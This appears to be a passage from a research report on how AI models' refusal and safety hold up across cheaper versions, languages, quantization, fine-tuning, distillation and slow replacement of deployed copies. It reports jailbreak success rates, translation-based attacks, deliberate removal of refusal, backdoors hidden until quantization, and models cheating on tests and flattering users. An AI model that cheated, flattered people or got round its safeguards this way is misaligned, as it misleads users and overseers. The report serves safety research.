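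Comparing models of the same generation is a better test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol is less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, and probably cheaper. Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, compared with 0.8% for Astra. In Gray Swan's tests, single jailbreak attempts succeeded against Sol 2.3% of the time on chemical weapons and 3.3% on biological ones, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 had the same cheating rate, and Opus 5.5 may be cheaper, since an earlier Fable model cost twice as much as the Opus models before it. These pairs suggest that a developer can make a less expensive model almost as safe as its best one, but neither pair includes the very small models that run on a phone.

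The effect of model size remains untested because developers of leading closed models don't publish their parameter counts. Open weights are associated with more cheating, but all four open models cheated less than two of the closed ones. A host can add a missing filter for harmful requests, but that wouldn't remove the tendency to cheat, which probably comes from training and so sits in the weights.

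The results suggest that people choosing a cheap model are better off checking the safety of the exact version than relying on its price or origin. They also suggest checking more than one safety property, because Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions but cheated more than OpenAI's.

### Refusal in the languages of later adopters

CAISI doesn't break down its results for GLM-5.2 by language. Applying them to someone who writes in Swahili or Bengali means assuming that a model that refuses a request in one language will also refuse it in another. It may not, because developers have far more examples of refusals in English and Chinese than in most African or South Asian languages.

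Poor understanding can partly make up for weak refusals, as in the invented example, but that protection disappears as models improve. Suppose a new version understands all 100 requests in the second language but gets no further safety training. If it treats the newly understood requests like the others, it will refuse 73 and give 27 usable harmful answers, up from 15, even though its tendency to refuse has not weakened. Large improvements in language ability happen, as GPT models' progress in Japanese showed.

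People can exploit a model's weakness in a language they don't speak. An attacker can translate a request with free software, send it to the model, and translate the answer back. The language in which the model's refusals are weakest can therefore matter for misuse everywhere, even if few people use it for ordinary requests.

If an English safety test is machine-translated into another language, fluent speakers need to check both the requests and a sample of the judge's verdicts. A clumsy translation can make a request incomprehensible, so that the model looks safer than it is. The judge may also be weak in the language and misclassify a harmful answer as nonsense.

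The results should then include the share of all harmful requests that get a usable answer, which measures the present danger. They should also include how often the model refuses harmful requests it understands, which measures the safety property itself and is the better guide to what will happen when the model learns the language. Researchers can estimate how much the model understands from its answers to matching harmless requests.

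Confused answers belong in a separate category because their effect depends on the question. A nonsensical answer does no harm when someone asks for a bomb recipe, but it might when someone asks about a child's fever. A farmer who asks in Luganda about pesticide doses is unlikely to trigger a refusal and needs a correct answer.

A small developer could run a scaled-down version of this test before adapting a model. Sunflower's developers compared several models on how well they handled Ugandan languages. Adding 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in the main languages would have shown how often each model refused before any further training. Without that baseline, if the finished product refuses too few harmful requests, they can't tell whether their own training caused the problem or the model already had it when they downloaded it.

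## What compression, fine-tuning and distillation do to refusal

Many people use a modified version of a model rather than the weights its developer tested at release. Researchers have measured how quantization, fine-tuning and distillation change refusal, mostly in models small enough to run on a laptop or phone. Further training on harmless data usually weakens refusal, while compression weakens it in some models and strengthens it in others.

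### Rounding the weights

Quantizing a weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values it can take from about 65,000 to sixteen. Quantization software typically divides the weights into small groups, chooses sixteen evenly spaced levels for each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest level. If the levels are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. An error of 0.003 in one weight has no noticeable effect, but a model with three billion weights has three billion such errors, and the resulting errors in each layer's output carry into the next layer.

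Refusal may be especially sensitive to these errors because it depends heavily on a small part of the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without safety training. Most of the refusal that transferred came from the layers that process each token separately, especially those near the middle of the network. Copying more of the safety-trained layers sometimes made a model refuse less. If layers interact in this way, errors spread across all of them could either increase or decrease refusal.

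*Silent Alarm* (2026) cites conflicting earlier audits of quantized models, in which compression weakened refusal in some cases and accidentally strengthened it in others. In Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), refusal rates changed by up to 57 percentage points in some copies quantized to 4 bits or fewer. They never changed by more than three points in copies using Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the software llama.cpp.

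Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested a simple explanation for the disagreement among audits, that rounding the weights to 4 bits changes a model's refusal in the same way as any other disturbance of the same size. If so, the audits would disagree only because they used different models.

Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies in two settings. In the first, the reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, and Kaya measured whether the model continued. In the second, the model received jailbreak prompts and generated the whole reply.

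Individual answers were very unstable. An 8-bit copy is almost identical to the original, yet in the first setting it gave exactly the same reply to only 7% to 35% of requests, depending on the model. The judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of requests. These verdict changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful answers hardly changed. A few changed answers are therefore not evidence of damage, and Kaya counted only shifts in the overall rate.

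The table shows how the share of harmful answers changed in the 4-bit copies, in percentage points.

| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. The Llama copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

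Kaya also built fake rounding errors of the same size as the real ones, either by shuffling the real errors within each group of weights or by using random numbers. Across six copies of each model with these fake errors, the average change was +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. Single copies of Llama changed by as much as seven points, so one random control would have been misleading. Reversing the sign of every real error moved the estimates in the opposite direction, and scaling the errors up increased the change roughly in proportion.

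In two of the three models, 4-bit quantization has an effect larger than noise, and that effect comes from the particular pattern of rounding. Because each format rounds differently, audits of the same model can disagree. Q4_K_M did not shift refusal in Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B, but refusal did shift in another copy of Qwen with the same number of bits per weight.

*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026), a study mainly about fine-tuning, also found that the effect of quantization depended on the format. One 4-bit scheme raised a small multilingual model's share of unsafe answers by 2.9 percentage points, but the study detected no change with another.

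Ordinary quality checks can miss such shifts. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama, the model's predictions on harmless text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. None of the 8-bit copies shifted significantly, so Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows. This is mildly reassuring about CAISI's use of an 8-bit GLM-5.2, if that far larger model behaves like these small ones.

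The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. Kaya, the only human reader, also labeled 800 replies from the three models without knowing which copy had produced them. By these labels, Qwen's rate rose by 19 points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 33. The automatic judge had missed many replies that began to comply and then reached the length limit. The study also leaves out quantization-aware training, in which the developer trains the model to cope with rounding, as Google did for its compressed Gemma models.

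### Harmless data can weaken refusal

Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the desired answers more likely. It minimises

loss = −Σ ln p(aᵢ | uᵢ)

where uᵢ is a request in the training data, aᵢ is the desired answer, and p is the probability the model gives to that answer. If the data contain no harmful requests, the loss is the same whether or not the model still refuses them. Training may change the weights that refusal depends on, and nothing in the formula pulls them back. Each example also rewards the model for doing what the user asks.

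Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first drew wide attention to how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst score. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless dataset, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1% respectively.

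OpenAI kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights private and let customers fine-tune it only through OpenAI's service, but fine-tuning still weakened the model's refusals. The effect was largest for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage.

Qi and colleagues also added examples of refusal to the Alpaca data. With 250 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was still 22.1%. All these figures come from 2023 models, so they are a poor guide to how much a current model's refusals would weaken, though later studies have found the same kind of damage in newer models.

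### Testing derivatives that people have published

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had already put on Hugging Face, whereas researchers usually do the fine-tuning themselves under controlled conditions. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and narrowed these to about 1,300 with a keyword filter. A language model then scored each model's documentation, and the researchers chose by hand from the best-documented ones. They ran the full tests on eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B and four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B.

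Han and Takahashi also built a repair, a small set of weight changes that they compute once from the original model and can load onto any of its derivatives without further training. The table shows average scores on 15 public tests, from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote.

| Score | Llama original | Llama derivatives | Llama repaired | Qwen original | Qwen derivatives | Qwen repaired |
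|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Average | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

The eight models in the Llama group lost an average of 4.9 points of resistance to harmful requests, but this overstates the loss among derivatives because one of the eight is the version of Llama from before its safety training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Most of that comes from one derivative that lost 14 points, while the other six lost 1.3 points on average.

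The Qwen derivatives resisted harmful requests slightly better than the original on average, but refused far more harmless ones. One derivative, built to call other software, gained 18 points on harmful requests and lost 30 on harmless ones. Another, built for coding, lost 13 points on harmful requests.

It is unclear how well these tests measure refusal. One Llama derivative, which its maker had modified to remove refusal, scored only 1.9 points below the original. A Qwen derivative trained on harmful data scored only 2.7 points lower. Either those modifications worked badly or the tests barely detect them. All three judges agreed on only 22% of answers, and in some cases relying on a single judge would have reversed the repair's apparent effect on safety.

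Han and Takahashi also did not choose their models at random. They favoured well-documented models, deliberately included some unsafe ones, and did not weight them by use. Twelve models cannot represent the more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, and the researchers say that their averages are not population rates. Their results still show that derivatives of one model can differ by 20 or 30 points, so the safety of the original is a poor guide to the safety of a particular derivative.

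The repair raised the Llama group's resistance to harmful requests above that of the original, but it recovered only about 55% of the average score lost by the Llama group and 36% of that lost by the Qwen group. Three Llama derivatives ended with a lower average than before. In a trial on four models related to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen, the repair raised resistance to harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score on harmless ones by 7.6. In a similar trial with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it raised resistance to harmful requests by only 1.3 points.

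These trade-offs suggest that the repair makes models refuse more often without restoring the original model's ability to distinguish which requests to refuse. Still, computing it takes only a minute or two on one graphics processor, so a small developer could try it. Han and Takahashi did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

### The damage differs between languages

Many developers fine-tune models to work better in local languages. Nikkumbh and colleagues simulated this with Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They trained it on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds. They then sent it 291 harmful requests in those languages and in Swahili, which was not in the training data.

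An automatic safety classifier, known as a guard, labelled every answer for refusal and for unsafe content. The survival column shows the refusal rate after training divided by the rate before it.

| Language | Refusal rate before (%) | Refusal rate after (%) | Survival | Change in answers flagged as unsafe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.1 | 65.8 | 0.93 | +0.9 |
| Korean | 59.8 | 49.5 | 0.83 | +12.7 |
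| Chinese | 66.3 | 58.2 | 0.88 | +4.4 |
| Swahili | 50.9 | 41.6 | 0.82 | +0.3 |

The model refused less in all four languages, including the one it never saw in training. But the guard flagged clearly more unsafe answers only in Korean (up from 5.2% to 17.9%) and Chinese. A lower refusal rate does not always mean more harm, because a model can stop refusing a harmful request and still give a harmless reply. The lack of a clear rise in Swahili offers limited reassurance, because the guard's labels too rarely matched the researchers' own.

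The unsafe share in Korean rose just as much when Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the training without any Korean. The rise therefore doesn't depend on bad Korean training data, though some of the original Korean examples did fail a quality check. A developer who tests only the languages in the training data could miss the largest loss of safety.

They also tested random weight changes as large as those from fine-tuning, and these did not raise the Korean rate. Kaya's random errors similarly had little effect on average. In both studies, the direction of the weight changes mattered more than their size.

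The share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, which suggests that the guard was reacting partly to a change in style rather than to harm. To check this, three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one training run without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, or roughly 40% to 75% of the 14.1-point rise that the guard measured on the same requests.

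The increase therefore looks real but smaller than the automatic measurement suggested. One author, reading under similar conditions, had also found more unsafe answers after training, but the difference was not significant. With a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, only two of four readers detected an increase, although the share of answers the guard flagged as unsafe rose from 19% to 40%.

Most of the experiments on derivatives rely on automatic judges, so their effect sizes are uncertain. The direction of the error varies; Kaya's judge, for example, found less harm than the human reader did. A change measured by one judge in English may also be weak evidence of that judge's accuracy in Korean or Swahili.

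Nikkumbh and colleagues tried two repairs during training. One adjusts each training step so that it conflicts less with examples of refusal. It left the Korean rate 4.4 points above the original model's, with no detected increase in needless refusals in English. The other adds to the training data five copies each of 47 refusals the model had written. That lowered the Korean rate to 6.2%, close to the original 5.2%, but needless refusals in English rose from about 10% to 15%.

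The second repair added only a few minutes to a 75-minute training run on a laptop. Developers like the makers of Sunflower could easily spare the time, and would then need to check that the model still answers ordinary questions. No human has read the repaired models' answers, so part of the improvement may come from the guard's bias toward explicit refusals.

### Copying answers without copying refusals

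In distillation, a student model learns from answers that its maker collects from a teacher model. If these are all solutions to maths and coding problems, the student gets no examples of how the teacher responds to a dangerous request, so it may learn to write good code without learning when to refuse. Many makers start with a student that already has safety training, and distillation can damage its existing tendency to refuse.

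*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, in several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made student models more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The template that wraps each training request could make the loss of safety worse. The experiments used a low-compute form of training that adjusts relatively few parameters, and automatic judges scored the results.

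Adding the teacher's refusals to the training data can make student models less safe, even though it is meant to preserve safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports this result for students trained on about 28,000 refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. A judge classed 57% of those refusals as simple and 33% as borderline cases.

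The researchers suggest that the student sees only the final refusal, not the reasoning behind it, so it could learn how to word a refusal without learning which requests to refuse. Jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher 3.1% of the time, and the researchers also suspect that its small weaknesses grew larger in the students. Both explanations are plausible, but the fall in safety alone does not show which is right.

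Distillation can also pass on unintended traits. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a student model picked up a modified teacher's hidden traits from training data unrelated to them. A teacher with damaged safety training might therefore pass on some of the damage, even through examples filtered for harmful content.

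Distillation can give much better results when developers design it to transfer safety. In the tests for *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student learned the teacher's safety features without becoming over-cautious.

### Passing on safety learned in pretraining

Most developers teach a model to refuse after it has learned from a huge amount of text. Safety pretraining changes the text itself. For SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safer text and turned the worst ones into refusals or educational articles. Its safety holds up much better under later fine-tuning, but pretraining a new model is expensive, and SafeLM is weaker at general tasks than the ordinary model it is based on.

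Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, asked whether an ordinary model could acquire this more durable safety from SafeLM. They compared two kinds of distillation. In the usual kind, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher corrects it token by token. The student minimises

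loss = average over its own answers of Σ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

where pₜ holds the student's probabilities for the next token at position t, and qₜ holds the teacher's. The divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p ÷ q) is zero when the two agree. Suppose the student gives a 60% chance to a token that continues a harmful answer and 40% to one that begins a refusal, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence is 1.14. If the student moves to 10% and 90%, it falls to 0.02.

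This method can address mistakes that the usual one cannot, because a teacher model that never begins a harmful answer gives the student no examples of stopping partway through one.

After distillation, the researchers fine-tuned each model on school maths problems and measured how often it answered harmful requests, averaged over four tests. All the models also had the same ordinary safety training.

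| Model | Harmful answers before maths training (%) | Harmful answers after it (%) | General accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with safety pretraining | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary model, no distillation | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| Student trained on SafeLM's answers | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| Student corrected on its own answers | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |

Before the maths training, the two students looked almost equally safe. Afterwards, the one trained on SafeLM's answers did slightly worse than a model with no distillation. A test at release would not have revealed the difference. Anyone who expects other people to fine-tune a model would learn more by fine-tuning a copy on harmless data and then repeating the safety test.

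Distilling SafeLM into larger models from another family gave a smaller benefit. After maths training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 11.9% of the time with on-policy distillation and 16.7% without it. The 1.7-billion-parameter student's advantage shrank to about six points when a tenth of the later training data consisted of harmful examples, and disappeared when a fifth did.

Shang and colleagues also passed on a lack of knowledge to a student model, using a teacher that had never seen hazardous biology in pretraining. The student scored 31.3% on a test of that knowledge, and 32.0% after maths training. The score of a model that had learned the material and then had it suppressed by a standard method rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. The student kept more of its general ability than its teacher had, though less than the model with suppressed knowledge. This supports the view of Tse and colleagues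 that filtering training data is among the most durable defences.

All the safety results depend on one small teacher model, because few safety-pretrained models exist. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities for each token of the student's text, so a company that only has access to another model's answers cannot use it.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Whether distilled models lack safeguards has become a political question. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. China dismissed the accusation the next day, ahead of planned talks between the two countries, according to *China hits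 back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026).

Anthropic has separately attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven laboratories in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that these disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI overall depends on distillation. They also concern the copying of capabilities and do not address whether the resulting models are safe.

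The evidence that distillation makes these models less safe is indirect. Experiments show that training a model on another model's answers can weaken refusal, and CAISI and other testers have found weak safeguards in several Chinese models. But safeguards vary widely among the accused companies' models. Almost every jailbreak attempt on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded, whereas Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests even when testers used a jailbreak. If both companies distilled American models, distillation alone cannot explain this difference.

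Each company also does its own safety training, and the amount may vary. To isolate the effect of distillation, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare refusals. Only the companies have the data to do this for their own products, and the dispute has not produced such a comparison.

Whatever the companies did in training, a student does not inherit the filters and account monitoring around its teacher.

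### Deliberate removal

People with access to open weights can also remove refusal on purpose, and many publish the resulting models. Developers have tried to make weights resist harmful retraining, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports defeating two leading defenses in tests, one of them almost completely.

Repairs for accidental damage, such as loading a patch or adding refusals to the training data, do little when someone has removed refusal deliberately, because that person has no reason to use them. The biology experiment suggests that a model's lack of knowledge is harder to undo than its refusal, although the researchers tested this only against harmless retraining.

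Sabotage can also stay hidden until a model is compressed. Kaya cites experiments in which attackers prepared models that behaved well at full precision and badly once quantized. A company that tests the original download and then serves a 4-bit copy would not notice the sabotage.

### How much each route costs

The table shows the results as survival. For studies that report harmful answers, the safety level is the share of requests that did not produce one. A value above 1 means the derivative gave fewer harmful answers than the original.

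| Route | Survival | Models tested | How far the evidence agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | About 1 | Three with 3–4 billion parameters | No significant change in any of them |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.92 to 1.19 | The same three | Studies disagree on the direction, and some other formats cause much larger changes |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.72 to 0.93 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and two with 3–7 billion parameters | Most studies find a loss, but its size depends on the language and the judge |
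| Published derivatives, on average | 0.91 for Llama, 1.01 for Qwen | Twelve with 1–2 billion parameters | The two families differ, and the sample is not representative |
| Copying a safe teacher's answers, then fine-tuning | 0.85 | One with 1.7 billion parameters | A single study with one teacher |
| Correcting the student's own answers, then fine-tuning | 0.95 | One with 1.7 billion parameters | The same study, with a smaller benefit in larger students |
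| Deliberate removal | Can fall close to 0 | Several with 1–8 billion parameters | Current protections raise the effort but do not prevent it |

These ratios are only roughly comparable because the studies use different requests and judges and count different things as failures. For instance, Qi and colleagues counted only the worst answers, while Kaya also counted partial compliance. The two rows on distillation measure how well a student's safety withstands later training, not how much of the teacher's safety it acquired.

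Ratios close to 1 can also hide a serious change. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and a derivative gives them to 10%, survival is still 0.91, but the derivative gives ten times as many harmful answers. For a model that starts out very safe, the number of failures is often more useful than the ratio.

Many derivatives go through more than one of these changes. When Nikkumbh and colleagues loaded their fine-tuned model in a 4-bit format, its share of unsafe answers rose by 2.9 percentage points on top of the increase from fine-tuning. The original model's share had risen by the same amount in that format. The two effects added up in this case, but a format that strengthens refusal could partly offset the damage from fine-tuning.

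The largest gap in the evidence concerns model size. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published, the largest model in these experiments had 27 billion parameters, so the results are most relevant to copies that run on phones, laptops and single graphics processors. Hosting companies often serve models many times larger, and refusal in those models may be more robust or fail in other ways.

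## Whether fixes reach models already in use

A developer that learns of a simple jailbreak can train a version of its model that resists it. Repair lag is the time between the release of such a safety fix and its arrival in the copies people use. Even a copy that nobody has compressed or retrained can fall behind, because testers and attackers keep finding new weaknesses after release.

### From a flaw to a fixed copy

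| Step | Who can complete it | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw | The developer, outside testers or users | Nobody tests the language or task where it occurs |
| Someone trains and releases a fix | The developer or, for open weights, anyone with the skill and hardware | Cost, or more interest in new abilities |
| Hosts adopt the new version | Each hosting company | Customers who want the old version |
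| Makers of derivatives rebuild | Whoever made the derivative | Cost, lost training data or loss of interest |
| Users replace their copies | Whoever runs the copy | They don't know about the fix, or prefer the old model |

Repair lag is counted from the release of the fix, so it excludes the first two steps. Those steps still add to how long people are exposed, and a developer may never take the second. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged.

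The number of steps before a fix reaches a user depends on how they get the model. Someone who uses the developer's own app gets the fix as soon as the developer switches the app to the new version. Someone who runs a compressed copy of a fine-tuned Qwen has to wait for Alibaba to release the fix, for the maker of the fine-tuned version to adopt it, and for someone to compress the result, and then has to notice the new file and download it. A patch that loads onto any derivative, like Han and Takahashi's, could shorten the wait, but users would still have to install it.

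Frequent model releases don't guarantee quick safety fixes. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of open models, lists ten that came out in the 12 days to 5 September 2026, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.3, which followed nine days later. But a new model isn't necessarily safer, and Anthropic found weak safeguards in GLM-5.3. A new model may also be too large for a user's hardware or have a less permissive licence. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, which is too large for a phone, so people who run models on their phones can't get a fix that exists only in that model.

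### Hosted models and their retirement

Developers can replace a hosted model quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Developers can also improve the filters around their models, which can protect customers on both old and new versions.

Companies that build products on an API often choose a particular model version, and AI developers give them time to switch before retiring it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for most models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days.

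Old versions usually remain available for much longer than the notice period. OpenAI scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to run until 23 October 2026. Anthropic's listed dates imply that it released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026 and that it keeps each one available for at least a year. Opus 5 cheated far more often than Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test, but customers can keep using it until at least 24 July 2027, ten months after Opus 5.5 came out.

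The same model can also have different end dates in different channels. The table gives GPT-4o's end dates from OpenAI's help page, OpenAI's November 2026 list of retirements, and a reply to a question from Patel (2026) on Microsoft's support forum.

| Where people used GPT-4o | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
| Standard deployments on Microsoft's Azure | 31 March 2026 |
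| Custom versions of ChatGPT for business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, for the last two dated versions | 14 January 2027 |

Users can also resist a model's retirement. VentureBeat describes a campaign to keep GPT-4o and a critic who considered the model unsafe because it flattered people and reinforced their delusions. He saw the campaign as a sign of how strongly the model had influenced its users.

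When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, only 0.1% of daily users still chose it, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), a minor news site. But a month later it was still the most common model in the requests examined for Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which covers more than a thousand companies that use Datadog's monitoring software. About 22% of those companies were using it. App users probably switch when the default changes, whereas a company has to edit its code and test the result. Datadog found that companies add new models quickly but drop old ones slowly.

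Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched code changes on GitHub to measure how slowly programmers replace retired models and services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. The median replacement came 39 days after it.

Longer notice was associated with earlier action. About 89% of the changes were late for Anthropic's models, which had roughly two to four months' notice, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. The Assistants API was also harder to replace than a single model name, which may have encouraged customers to plan ahead.

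In a hand-checked sample of the late changes, 40% were repairs to products in use and others were routine updates or tidying up, so a late change doesn't always mean that a product had failed. Kim's data also leave out projects that never changed their code. Still, the results suggest that many customers move only when the old model shuts down, even if newer models are already available. A long notice period therefore prevents broken products but keeps an unsafe version in use for longer.

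Retiring a hosted model at least stops it from answering, so a neglected product usually fails rather than continuing to use an unsafe model. But the failure can be hard to spot. In one program Kim found, the breed identification feature returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

Hosts can also withdraw open-weight models. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* announced that the company would stop hosting both sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. But customers could still use either model through another host or run it themselves.

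### Copies that nobody can recall

Whether a downloaded copy of a model gets fixed depends on the person who runs it. The best evidence on how often people install fixes concerns Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer or server. Some owners leave their Ollama servers open to the internet without a password, so researchers can find them. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for these servers daily for a year, until February 2026, and found about 13,000 on an average day.

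The study tracked five security flaws that newer versions of Ollama had fixed. Depending on the flaw, only 0.4% to 2.9% of the servers that started with an unfixed version had upgraded by the end. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and the rest were still unfixed. For each flaw, at least 882 more servers appeared during the study already running outdated software.

The overall share of unfixed servers could still fall quickly. For one flaw, it fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers left and new ones arrived with newer software. But for the oldest flaw, which could let an attacker run code on the server, the share rose from 7.9% to 9.3%.

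Owners who expose a server without a password are probably more careless than most. A server that upgraded and changed its internet address would count as having disappeared. For both reasons, the upgrade rate for all self-run copies of Ollama is likely higher than 3%.

These fixes also changed Ollama, not the weights of the models it runs, so an owner who updates Ollama may keep running the same old model. Replacing a model is often harder than updating the program that runs it, because new weights can change any answer and the owner may have to test everything again.

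### The age of models in use

Download counts suggest that people mostly use old models. According to 华尔街见闻, no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face from January to July of that year, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. One older model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in those seven months. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* attributes this pattern to small, stable models that companies have already built into their products.

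This ranking is poor evidence about chatbot safety because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 only turns text into numbers for search and has no refusal behavior to fix.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) also found that automatic downloads by outdated software inflate the download counts of models from before 2023.

Even so, older models have many downloads in Lambert and Brand's figures, which cover only language models. In May 2026, the most downloaded model with 7–9 billion parameters was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from July 2024, with 152 million downloads. Chat versions of Llama 2, from 2023, were still in the top ten of two larger size classes.

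Those are totals since release, which favour older models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted downloads in 2025 alone and found more than 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Lambert and Brand give 476 million for all Llama models up to March 2026, so the two counts use different rules and neither is precise. Both counts show that models from 2024 remained popular well after newer ones came out.

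The models installed on Ollama servers are a closer measure of use. Four of the ten most common in Xu and colleagues' survey were versions of Llama 3, 3.1 or 3.2, all released in 2024, and the oldest had been out for almost two years when the survey ended. The most common model was SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, which is far too small to be a capable assistant. Its popularity suggests that many servers were experiments or automated set-ups. An installed model may also receive no requests.

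Paying developers seem to change models much faster. On OpenRouter, Llama's share of the tokens processed by the ten most used open models fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. New downloads for local use have also moved away from Llama. 华尔街见闻 reports that Qwen gets about 40 million downloads a month in GGUF, a file format for running models locally, more than five times as many as Llama.

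The age of the models in use therefore appears to depend heavily on how people access them. A model family can almost vanish from a platform where switching is easy while people keep old copies on their own machines. None of these sources measures how many requests go to private copies of each age, which would be the most useful figure for estimating how long fixes take to reach models in use.

### How slow replacement adds up

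The effect of slow replacement is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose owners replace half of all self-run copies each year, at a steady rate, and always install the fixed version. After t years, the share of copies that still lack the fix is

unfixed share = 0.5^t

After six months, t is 0.5 and the unfixed share is about 71%.

Suppose makers of derivatives need three months to rebuild them with the fix. Nobody can install a fixed derivative before then, so the formula for derivatives becomes 0.5^(t − 0.25) after three months. The last column assumes that 60% of self-run copies are derivatives.

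| Months since the fix | Unmodified copies still unfixed (%) | Derivatives still unfixed (%) | All self-run copies still unfixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 100 | 94 |
| 6 | 71 | 84 | 79 |
| 12 | 50 | 59 | 56 |
| 24 | 25 | 30 | 28 |

The true figures could be worse. If makers never rebuild a quarter of the derivatives and users keep running those, 15% of all self-run copies will never get the fix. If a fifth of replacements are also old versions, the unfixed share of unmodified copies after six months rises from 71% to 76%.

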